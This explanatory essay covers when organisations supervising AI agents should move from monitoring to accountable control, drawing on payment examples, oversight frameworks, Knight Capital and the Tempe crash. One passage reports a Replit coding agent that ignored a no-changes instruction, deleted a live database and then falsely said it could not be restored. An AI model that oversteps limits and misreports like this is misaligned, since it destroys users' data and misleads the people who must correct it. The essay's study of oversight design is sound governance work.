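# When human oversight of autonomous AI systems must move from monitoring to accountable control

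## Monitoring, accountability and the signals for moving between them

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements by which people keep an automated system within acceptable bounds and correct it when it goes wrong. When AI systems only produced scores, drafts and recommendations, a person usually decided what to do with them. Many organisations now let AI systems send messages, change records and move money, often hundreds of times a day, while staff watch and step in when something looks wrong. Watching is sometimes enough, but in other cases the organisation needs a named person who has real authority over the system and answers for what it does. Regulators, standards bodies, philosophers and practitioners have all tried to say when that is necessary, but they use the same few terms in different senses, so this section starts by defining them.

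### Agents and three ways to supervise them

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, over several steps, without asking a person at each one. A tool is a connection that lets the system affect something outside itself, such as write access to a database or a link to a bank. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no agreed definition but describes agents in much the same way, as systems that plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets. It also separates an agent's action-space, which is the range of things it can do with its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it can decide how to reach the goal. An agent with broad permissions and a rigid script has a large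 action-space and little autonomy.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent pays 400 invoices a day, averaging £2,000 each, or about £800,000 in total. About £4,000 of this goes on two wrong payments, an error rate of 0.5%. Each payment becomes final within seconds. The agent flags 10% of its payments, or 40 a day, for human review, but only after making them. One clerk, who works seven hours a day, checks the flags. The clerk first sees a flag after 15 minutes and takes six minutes to check it, so 40 flags take four hours and leave the clerk with time to spare. It is unknown how many of the two wrong payments are flagged.

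The company could supervise this agent in three ways. The first is review, often called human-in-the-loop, in which a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. If approving an invoice took the same six minutes as checking a flag, 400 approvals would take 40 hours of work a day, and the company would need almost six clerks. The second is monitoring, often called human-on-the-loop, in which the system acts on its own while people, like the clerk here, watch and may intervene. The third is accountable control, in which a named person, the accountable owner, has the authority to set the system's powers and limits and to stop it, and must answer for its results. In the payments company, the owner could decide how much the agent may pay and to whom, could switch it off, and would have to explain the two wrong payments a day.

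Existing work already describes human authority over a whole system. In 2019, the European Union's expert group on AI used the phrase "human-in-command" for the capability to oversee a system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it, a definition that *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Accountable control also requires that a named person hold this authority and answer for it.

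IMDA uses payments as one example of the settings between approving every action and approving none. A company can require the agent to ask for approval before every significant step, such as a payment, or only before critical ones, such as a payment above a fixed amount. At the loosest setting, the agent acts without asking for approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. The payments agent runs at this setting.

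Hiring more people to monitor an agent would not necessarily help. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If she approves each reply, she loses the efficiency that made her delegate. If she looks only at aggregate patterns, she learns of a harm only after it has built up. They conclude that she must do much of her supervising before the agent starts, by setting rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reviews what happened and revises the rules. They keep live intervention as a complement. Their argument about where supervision can fit is philosophical, and it leaves open how well advance rules work in practice.

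### Doing the work, answering for it and paying for it

Ryan McDonough, Head of Legal Tech Engineering at KPMG Law, developed a governance framework called Loop in his independent writing. His paper on the framework, *Who Is Actually in the Loop?*, distinguishes responsibility, accountability and liability, which people conflate in ordinary speech. He defines responsibility as doing the work, which an organisation can delegate to a system. He defines accountability as being answerable for the outcome, and liability as bearing the legal or financial consequences.

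Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Suppose the payments agent pays one £2,000 invoice twice. The agent made the payments, but the person in the company who must explain to the board or the auditors how this could happen is accountable. Liability is the legal duty to bear the consequences of harm or breach. It determines whether the company must bear the £2,000 loss itself or can recover the money from the software's vendor, and it may well fall on someone other than the accountable owner. McDonough notes that companies can often shift the cost of liability by contract, indemnity or insurance, although liability under statute, to regulators or to third parties may stay with whoever the law assigns it to.

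He argues that accountability should not be left with the software, because nobody can sanction, dismiss or strike off a program. He borrows only in part from the law of agency, under which a principal is bound by what an authorised agent does. In law, software is a tool rather than an agent, and the organisation that uses it is responsible for the consequences. The practice of defining authority, setting limits and keeping records still carries over from human delegation.

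The argument supports holding the organisation accountable, but it does not establish that one named individual must be. In an earlier version of *The Accountability Gap in Agentic AI*, McDonough wrote that accountability "sits with a named person". The later version accepts that in law it may sit with the organisation or with particular office-holders, and makes the named owner a requirement of his framework. The later position is better. Some laws, including the EU AI Act, do have rules that require particular people, but where no such law applies, a company that names an accountable owner is choosing how to govern itself and needs separate reasons for that choice.

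The meaning of "responsibility" varies between documents. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* uses it to mean a causal link between an actor and an outcome, sometimes with a moral expectation, while McDonough uses it to mean carrying out a task. Their definitions of "accountability" are closer. For the OECD, it is the expectation that organisations and individuals will ensure their AI systems function properly and be able to demonstrate this, for example by documenting key decisions or allowing audits.

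### Control and oversight

A second pair of terms, "control" and "oversight", divides the subject differently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how people use both terms, inside and outside AI, and found them conflated almost everywhere. They propose separating the two by when they happen and at what level. Control is operational. People build it in before a system runs, or exercise it while the system runs, to prevent a failure. A spending cap in the payment software is control, and so is a person whose approval the software waits for. Oversight either happens after the fact or belongs to policy and governance. It includes audits, incident reports, appeals and liability, which detect failures, repair them, or give somebody a reason to prevent the next one.

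Manheim and Homewood class human-on-the-loop monitoring as active oversight, meaning that people are involved in real time and either intervene or fix the failures they find. They argue that oversight meant to prevent harm requires control. An alert about an unusual transaction, for example, prevents harm only if the person who receives it has a way to stop the transaction, understands what is going wrong, and can act before the damage is done.

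The payments clerk has no such means. The flag appears after the payment, which becomes final within seconds, and the clerk cannot finish checking even the first flag until 21 minutes have passed. Manheim and Homewood mention bank fraud as a case where late detection is still useful, because a bank can sometimes reverse the transaction, but nobody can reverse these payments. At most, the clerk's findings may help the company avoid repeating the errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes a similar case, in which an agent asks for a person's view after doing something irreversible, as "notification rather than control".

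The division is not always clear, as its proposers admit. A manager can accurately describe a factory line with an inspector at the end as either an automated process plus oversight or one larger system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood let management choose, provided it states clearly what the supervision is for and how it achieves that purpose.

The wider field has not adopted their vocabulary either. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, uses "oversight" in nearly the opposite way. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as a person's active involvement in monitoring a system, with the ability to intervene, and focuses on what happens in real time. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), includes "human control and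 monitoring" in oversight. Baum and colleagues call setting rules in advance "anticipatory oversight", though Manheim and Homewood would call much of it control. A company that promises "human oversight" may therefore mean that someone can stop a payment, or only that someone will read about it later.

Accountable control combines two things that Manheim and Homewood separate. Setting limits and stopping the system are control in their sense. They place accountability, the duty to answer for the system, beyond both control and oversight, and say that even meaningful oversight does not guarantee it. In practice, a company can have one without the other. It may have a strict payment cap that nobody is responsible for, or an "owner" on an organisation chart who has no power to change the cap.

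### The six signals

When should an organisation go from monitoring to accountable control? McDonough's answer is the most explicit on offer. He calls accountable control "Human-Accountable-for-the-Loop", or HAL, and Loop's *Designing effective monitoring* lists six signals, that is, conditions that count as reasons for the move:

1. The system takes irreversible actions before anyone can intervene.
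2. Nobody clearly answers for outcomes in the stretches between interventions.
3. The system's actions reach outsiders, by creating obligations, sending communications or having legal consequences.
4. Monitoring is nominal, and staff routinely ignore the alerts.
5. The system's volume or autonomy has outgrown the original design of the monitoring.
6. A failure would have legal or regulatory consequences, or a significant impact on clients.

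Whether anyone can intervene in time depends on the intervention window, the time between the first sign of a harmful action and the moment its effect can no longer be undone. For the payments agent, this window is seconds at most. Nominal monitoring exists in documents but does not detect or stop harmful actions in practice. The original design of the monitoring implies an operating envelope, the set of tasks, tools, values, volumes and running times for which the organisation approved the system and its monitoring.

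Loop introduces the list by saying that monitoring stops being adequate when a system acts faster than people can respond or when accountability becomes unclear. The list covers more than these two cases. For example, an agent that sends letters to customers slowly, under an attentive and clearly accountable monitor, still shows the signal about outsiders. That signal and the one about serious impact concern how much is at stake, and neither shows that the monitoring has failed. McDonough sets no thresholds or weights and does not say whether one signal is enough.

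The list is a practitioner's proposal, and nobody has published a test of it. A test might compare organisations that acted on the signals with similar ones that did not, and count the harmful actions that got through in each group. McDonough's website has a benchmarks page, *How does your estate compare?*, with average readiness scores by sector (31 out of 40 for financial services, 21 for retail), but all the figures are labelled modelled estimates, to be replaced with real data once enough organisations have submitted results.

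The list gains support from other work that reached several of the same concerns from different starting points. Manheim and Homewood warn of harm that arrives faster than a person can understand and react, of alert fatigue, and of changes in use that make existing supervision ineffective. IMDA treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as a main factor in its risk. Because this agreement comes from reasoning about the problem, it is a good reason to examine each signal but little evidence of how often each one precedes actual harm.

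### Escalation without a ranking

The framework contains a tension over whether its three patterns are ranked. McDonough, in *A model for human governance of AI*, denies that they form "a ranking from weak to strong", and Loop's *Three ways humans govern AI* says that they are not a maturity ladder. But the heading for the six signals is about when to "escalate" from monitoring to HAL, and "escalate" usually implies moving to a higher level.

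Part of this is easy to repair. A lawyer who reviews every clause summary that an AI system drafts is not governing it badly, and would gain little from a heavier arrangement. So the patterns need not rank across different kinds of work. Escalation concerns one system whose circumstances have changed, or whose supervision has turned out not to work. (It also helps to keep the word for that. In Loop's *The accountability framework for agentic workflows*, which sets out eight domains of accountability, "escalation" means an agent passing a single case to a person. "Hand-over" is a clearer name for that, and it leaves "escalation" for moving a whole system from monitoring to accountable control.)

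Other parts of Loop are harder to repair, including its decision tree for choosing a pattern. Under one question, monitoring likely fits if the system runs continuously or at scale and humans intervene when needed. Under the next, HAL likely fits if the system acts without review of every action. The payments agent meets both conditions.

The patterns also overlap on the monitoring side. Loop's checklist for good monitoring already includes a named individual who has the authority to pause the system and is accountable for what it does even when nobody intervenes. An organisation that shows the signal about missing accountability has therefore fallen short of Loop's own standard for monitoring, and might reasonably fix that before considering a larger change.

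Loop and IMDA differ on how oversight should change when actions are irreversible. Loop's *Making review genuine* counts irreversible, external or legally binding actions among the reasons to consider moving from review to another oversight model. IMDA treats irreversible actions as a reason to require human approval. McDonough partly agrees with IMDA, since Loop recommends HAL "with approval gates" for work such as filing regulatory documents, and a gate at which a person approves an action is a form of review.

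These difficulties mostly go away if the patterns are layers that an organisation can combine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes effective designs as using monitoring for most cases and individual approval above a certain value. McDonough's framework also fits this view, because it makes monitoring one of the eight domains that an accountable owner must look after. On this reading, escalation keeps the monitoring and adds a person with authority over what the agent may do. A clerk with the power to pause the payments agent could stop the next payment, but only someone who sets its limits beforehand can affect whether a wrong £2,000 goes out.

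## Irreversible actions and the time left to intervene

The first signal on McDonough's list, irreversible action before anyone can intervene, combines a fact about the action with a fact about the clock. The clock is easier to check. A person watching an agent has to notice a sign of trouble, understand it, decide what to do and carry the decision out. Monitoring can prevent a harm only if these steps fit inside the intervention window:

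time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window

Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because a clerk with plenty of time may still look at a wrong invoice and approve it. Loop's monitoring checklist applies the same idea, calling for realistic response times and a pause that takes effect before an irreversible action is complete.

### The payments agent against the clock

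The payments agent fails the test because the clerk needs at least 21 minutes and the window lasts seconds at most. Even a clerk who saw each flag immediately and checked it in one minute would be too late.

The clerk can do more about an error that repeats. Suppose the agent makes its 400 payments over the clerk's seven-hour working day, about 57 an hour, and starts sending money to a wrong account. It makes about 20 more payments, worth £40,000, while the clerk deals with the first flag. If the clerk can then pause the agent, the later payments are safe, but any of those 20 with the same fault are lost.

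Suppose the company changes the software so that the agent flags a payment before making it, and the bank instruction is then held for an hour. The clerk still needs 21 minutes, so the 60-minute window passes the test with 39 minutes to spare, although neither the agent nor the clerk has become better at the job.

This calculation assumes that flags arrive one at a time. Forty flags spread evenly over seven hours arrive every ten and a half minutes, so the clerk finishes each one before the next. If several arrive together, the clerk finishes the first after 21 minutes and each later one six minutes after the last. The seventh check ends at 57 minutes and the eighth at 63, three minutes after the payment has gone out. If the agent processes the day's invoices in one batch and raises all 40 flags at once, the last check ends after four and a quarter hours. The company should therefore base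 the length of the hold on its busiest hour rather than on an average hour.

The company also has to decide what happens when the hour runs out. If the payment goes ahead unless the clerk objects, a payment flagged after the clerk has gone home will go through unreviewed. If the payment waits until the clerk approves it, the company has introduced review for a tenth of its payments. IMDA recommends the second default, refusing the action when human supervisors are unreachable. Neither default helps with a wrong payment that the agent never flags, because nothing alerts the clerk to it. Holding all 400 payments for an hour could help, but only if another check ran during that time, such as an automatic search for duplicate invoice numbers.

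### How process plants budget the time

Engineers in refineries and chemical plants have long done this calculation. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, uses the term process safety time for the period between a failure that could cause a hazardous event and the event itself, if no safety function acts. The operator never has all of this time, because the intervention window starts only at the first sign of the failure.

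Suppose a tank will overflow 20 minutes after its inlet valve sticks open. This interval is the process safety time. The level alarm sounds after eight minutes, and the flow takes two minutes to stop once somebody closes a second valve. That leaves the operator ten minutes to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act, which ISA-18.2, the American standard on managing alarms, calls the allowable response time. Stopping an AI agent can involve a similar delay if payments already in the bank's queue still go out after someone presses stop.

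Even when operators have enough time to respond, functional-safety practice limits how much risk reduction a plant can credit to them. IEC 61511 lets a plant claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from its ordinary control system, meaning one not built to the standard's requirements for safety systems. The same limit applies to an operator responding to an alarm from that system, so the plant's calculations must assume that the alarm and response together fail at least one time in ten. If the operator has too little time to respond, analysts normally credit no risk reduction at all. ISA-18.2 sets no such figure, but it calls for plants to record what the operator should do about each alarm and what happens if nobody does it.

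If the payments company applied the one-in-ten assumption to its clerk, and the agent flagged and held both of the day's wrong payments, the clerk would miss an average of 0.2 a day, or one every five days. If the agent flagged only one of the two, an average of 1.1 wrong payments a day would still go out, costing £2,200. The quality of the flags therefore matters more here than the reliability of the clerk. One in ten may also be too optimistic. It is a planning assumption for trained operators answering clear alarms, while the clerk sees 40 flags a day, of which at most two matter, and people watching AI agents do miss dangerous commands.

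### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, order-routing software ran out of control at Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The software was conventional, not an AI agent, but the case is unusually well documented, and people watched the machine do damage they could not stop in time. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out its findings in a settlement order, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

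According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. An old function on that server no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes, the router made four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

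The first sign had come at 8:01 that morning, when an internal system sent the first of 97 emails that named the router and the faulty function. Knight then had 89 minutes to fix the fault without loss before the market opened at 9:30. But it had not designed the emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read such messages.

After the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one internal account, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, raised no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and lagged when volume was high. They also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused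 the same fault on those servers.

Under the timing test, Knight failed to detect the problem before the market opened and to understand it afterwards. A firm can shorten the second step by letting people stop a system before they diagnose it, provided that stopping is safe and they know in advance that they may do it. It can also make the shutdown automatic. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. The SEC found that Knight broke the rules partly by relying on tools that could not block orders. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in another part of the firm.

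### What makes an action reversible

Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, so each trade was in one sense reversible, but reversing millions of them was expensive. The type of action therefore does not determine whether anyone can undo it.

Whether an action can be reversed often depends on other people. In IMDA's example, an agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can easily rebook it, but one that has emailed an outside party cannot take the message back. A change to a company's own records also becomes hard to reverse once it creates an obligation to someone else, such as through a contract or a sale. Even a final payment is sometimes recoverable in practice. A regular supplier who is paid £2,000 twice will probably return the extra payment or deduct it from the next bill, but a fraudster will keep the money.

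Whether a change to data can be reversed depends largely on backups. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to his posts on X at the time, he had told the agent to make no changes without permission. In the second week it deleted the live database within seconds, along with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then reported that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating its customers' test databases from their live ones.

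Lemkin could not have stopped the deletion by watching. The backup gave him hours or days to intervene instead of seconds, but he nearly missed that window because he believed the agent. An organisation that relies on a backup should therefore test restoring from it beforehand and keep it where the agent cannot delete it. A good record in tests does not show that an agent's mistakes can be repaired. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that much of the evidence about agents comes from settings that researchers can reset, while a short call to a live service may affect a real bank or hospital. It proposes widening what an agent may do only where there is evidence of failure detection and safe recovery, among other safeguards.

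A series of reversible steps can also lead to an irreversible result. Suppose the payments agent changes a supplier's bank details, matches an invoice to the new details, and pays it. Anyone could correct the first two steps before the payment, so a monitor who reviewed them one at a time would see nothing irreversible. IMDA describes a similar cascade, in which an agent invents an inventory figure that leads to excess stock orders in later steps. The figure is quick to correct, but by then the company may have agreed to buy the goods. The intervention window for an early step therefore closes when a later step makes its effects permanent, so a company has to measure that window over the whole sequence.

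### What an hour's delay is worth

Holding a payment has drawbacks, so the company needs a reason to think the delay is worthwhile. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) gave a general argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the example of wild land that a developer could build on now or later. The benefits of building and of preserving are uncertain, but more will be known later, and building cannot be undone. Someone who compares only the average benefits today will build too readily, because preserving the land also keeps open a choice they can make later with better information. Claude Henry (1974) reached much the same result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect. Both results hold even for a decision-maker who does not dislike risk.

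A simplified version for the payments company is that a hold is worth its cost if

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the payment is wrong, q is the chance that the clerk catches the error during the hold, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the delay. Suppose one of the day's two wrong payments is among the 40 flags, so that p is 2.5%, and the clerk catches nine errors in ten. With a loss of £2,000, the hold is worth £45 for each flagged payment. The clerk already spends six minutes on every flag, so the only extra cost is that a supplier waits another hour, which will rarely come to £45.

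If neither of the wrong payments is flagged, p is zero and the hold has no value. Waiting has value only when useful information arrives during the wait and somebody can act on it. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A tax payment held past its deadline may incur a penalty, and an agent that blocks stolen bank cards should not wait an hour before acting. The argument from option value supports a delay only where it does little harm and can bring useful information.

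### If even an email is irreversible

Taken literally, the signal about irreversible actions would apply to almost any agent that takes actions, since even an email can't be undone once someone has read it. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions that may need human approval include sending communications, permanently deleting data and making payments. On that reading, an agent that writes to suppliers to confirm their payments would need the same treatment as one that can erase the accounts.

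The objection is right about the literal reading, and it shows that irreversibility alone cannot justify escalation. Loop treats serious impact as a separate signal, and it makes sense to consider the two together. A misspelt confirmation is permanent but trivial, while a system failure that stops all payments for a day may be completely repairable and still do serious harm. Severity is harder to judge in advance than irreversibility, since the same email tool can send a thank-you note or a confidential price list.

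When Dayos, an enterprise automation company that IMDA uses as a case study, gave an agent its internal IT requests, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The approach is sensible, but Dayos is too confident in describing every action in the first group as reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it again but cannot take back what the impostor has already read.

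Canada's federal government has put a similar combination into binding policy. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal institutions use to make or support administrative decisions about people and businesses, so it would not apply to a private company's payments agent. The April 2023 version set four levels of impact, from Level I, where decisions had little or no impact and their effects were usually reversible and brief, to Level IV, where the impact was very high and the effects were often "irreversible and perpetual". A system could decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

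The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft for that amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the four levels and the human final decision at the top two. In the May 2026 version of the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the guidance departments now use to find their level, the level still depends partly on reversibility, and human involvement still increases with the level.

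An irreversible effect cannot by itself bring a system up to Level III, where a human must decide, and this is a reasonable answer to the objection about emails. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Reversibility comes under a group of 20 questions about impact, which together are worth at most 52 points, or 31% of the total, and Level III starts at 51%.

The tool's instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department does not know the answer to a question is harder to defend. A department that does not know whether it could reverse a decision must score it as though it carried the least risk. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument supports more caution, because uncertainty that time may resolve is a reason to avoid committing.

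### Limits that work before the action

If an agent's actions are irreversible, serious and too fast for the people monitoring it to stop, naming an accountable owner will not undo them. Knight already had a senior person answerable for its controls. The rule it broke requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's risk controls comply, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. The SEC found the certificate's wording defective because of a drafting error, but correct wording would not have stopped the orders either.

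An owner has to act before the agent does. For the payments agent, the owner could hold flagged payments for an hour, refuse any that nobody has checked by then, and set a daily maximum. The payment software has to enforce these limits. Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction to the agent, and the agent did not follow it. IMDA likewise prefers system-level controls, especially for riskier actions, because an agent may bypass or lose track of instructions in its prompt.

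Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company featured in another of IMDA's case studies, describes such an arrangement for its own payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps total transfers at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The director does not need to watch the run or react to an alarm, because the authorisation limits the possible loss before any money moves.

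A limit of this kind bounds the damage but does not prevent every error. The payments agent normally pays out £800,000 a day. A daily cap of £1 million would not stop wrong payments on a normal day, and would still allow a loss of £1 million on the worst day. A lower cap would protect more money but delay payments to genuine suppliers on busy days. The owner has to decide in advance how to balance possible losses against delays.

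## When nobody clearly answers for what the system does

Somebody at the payments company decides how much money to risk for speed, even if only by keeping the vendor's default settings for the agent. McDonough's second signal, that nobody clearly answers for outcomes between interventions, applies when nobody has to explain that decision or the wrong payments that result.

### Why a rota may contain nobody to ask

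In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who owes an explanation, and a forum, which can question and judge it. The actor can face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as having to give the explanation in front of television cameras. If no consequences are possible, Bovens thinks the actor is only supplying information. He was writing about European public institutions, but the definition also fits a company, where the forum might be the board, the auditors or a court.

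Bovens also separates accountability from transparency. A complete log of the payments agent's actions would help an auditor, but somebody still has to explain why the company let the agent work that way.

Suppose the company splits the clerk's job between two people, one for the morning and one for the afternoon. At ten past eleven the agent pays a £2,000 invoice for the second time and does not flag it. The auditors ask how this could happen. The morning clerk can explain every flag that came up, but this payment was not among them, and the afternoon clerk was not at work. Neither of them chose what the agent flags or decided to run it without a check for duplicates. Other people made those choices before either shift began. The auditors' question is reasonable, but the rota only settles who is watching at a given hour, and nobody on it is obliged to answer. This is the normal situation,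 since the agent does not flag 360 of its 400 daily payments.

### Many hands

The auditors could question people across the company instead. They might learn that the supplier sent a reminder with a new invoice number, and that someone in purchasing uploaded it as a new bill. They might also learn that a vendor update last month made the agent less strict about near-identical invoices, that a project manager who has since left connected the agent to the bank, and that finance accepted the default settings. The second £2,000 might have stayed in the account if any of these people had acted differently, but none of them did anything very wrong.

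The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. He argued that because so many officials contribute to what a government does, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Bovens adds that people often leave before their decisions take effect, so that an organisation's conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software and described three further obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software producers claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability. All three are present when someone at the payments company says that AI makes mistakes and that the vendor's contract excludes losses.

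### From one responsibility gap to four

The problem of many hands arises even without AI, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines which learn create a new problem. We hold people responsible only for what they could know about and control. A machine that keeps learning from its surroundings behaves in ways that neither its makers nor its users can predict, so nobody meets these conditions. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do.

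Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that this covers only one kind of responsibility and one cause. A bureaucracy with no learning software can also produce harm that nobody is to blame for. They distinguish four gaps, which the payments agent can illustrate.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame, because nobody intended, foresaw or could control the wrong | Nobody could have known that the update would lead to duplicate payments |
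| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The clerk cannot tell a supplier why the agent rejected its invoice |
| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain their conduct to a public forum | A city council uses the agent, and the contractor keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm in the first place | The vendor thinks only about speed, and finance assumes that the vendor has dealt with duplicates |

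The distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Software that explains each payment would help the clerk talk to suppliers, but it would not give anyone the job of preventing duplicates. Insurance would replace the £2,000 but might make the company less careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that one technical or legal fix will be enough.

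They also have a good answer to Matthias. A military commander who deploys a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable can be culpable for the civilians it kills. Likewise, an executive who has seen the payments agent's 0.5% error rate can expect about two payments to go wrong tomorrow. The executive can't say which ones, but knows enough to answer for the decision to keep running the agent. Matthias's argument still holds only for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect.

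### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and within a year it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The term still has no agreed definition. The most developed philosophical version, which Santoni de Sio published with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018, sets two conditions.

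The tracking condition requires the software, staff and procedures together to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change the system's behavior. Suppose the finance department decides to stop paying a supplier it suspects of fraud, but the agent keeps paying because nobody updated its supplier list. The software worked as designed, but the system as a whole failed to track the department's reason. The software doesn't need to understand fraud, since it would be enough for a person to update the list.

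Baum and colleagues stress that a system can respond well to immediate reasons but badly to more distant ones. The payments agent might pay every invoice correctly on its due date but leave the company without enough cash for month-end wages. A clerk checking each payment separately would find nothing wrong.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system who knows enough about what it can and cannot do. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role. Different people each having some of these qualities is not enough. The vendor's engineers may know that their update weakened duplicate detection but see the company's losses as somebody else's concern, while the clerk would care about the losses but has never heard of the update.

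Neither condition specifies how much knowledge or responsiveness is enough, though supporters of meaningful human control criticize the older vocabulary for a similar gap. In *The End of the Loop*, which argues for using meaningful human control in military targeting, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) objects that "human in the loop" sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement and ignores decisions made earlier. Tracking and tracing improve on this by covering both the quality of control and earlier decisions, but someone applying them to a particular system still has to judge what counts as enough.

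### Blaming the nearest person

An organisation that looks for someone to blame usually finds someone, but it may be the wrong person. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator in such cases to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator has limited control over the automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology.

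One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by its certification standards, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares failures of AI with earlier technological disasters, gives a newer example. A medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not have, and the blame falls on the nurse whose job is now to catch such mistakes.

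Lawyers similarly worry that the operator becomes a "liability sponge" or "liability sink", taking on legal claims that might otherwise reach the manufacturer or employer. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) points out that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. Moral blame also falls on the operator, because their failure to step in is the easiest cause for observers to see.

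People can end up in this position in several ways. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams that include AI, describes operators who understand what is happening but have no real power over it. Others have to decide too quickly, have the wrong information, or react slowly because they have seldom had to intervene before.

Operators who have fewer choices do not necessarily hold anyone else more responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had people oversee an AI system that left them six, four, two or one possible interventions. Participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible regardless of how many options they had. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers should give overseers the knowledge and causal influence that moral responsibility requires.

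### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while an operator sat behind the wheel to monitor it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

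The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reported, and by then its braking could not handle the situation. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften a collision, and relied on the operator to do so. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

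The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

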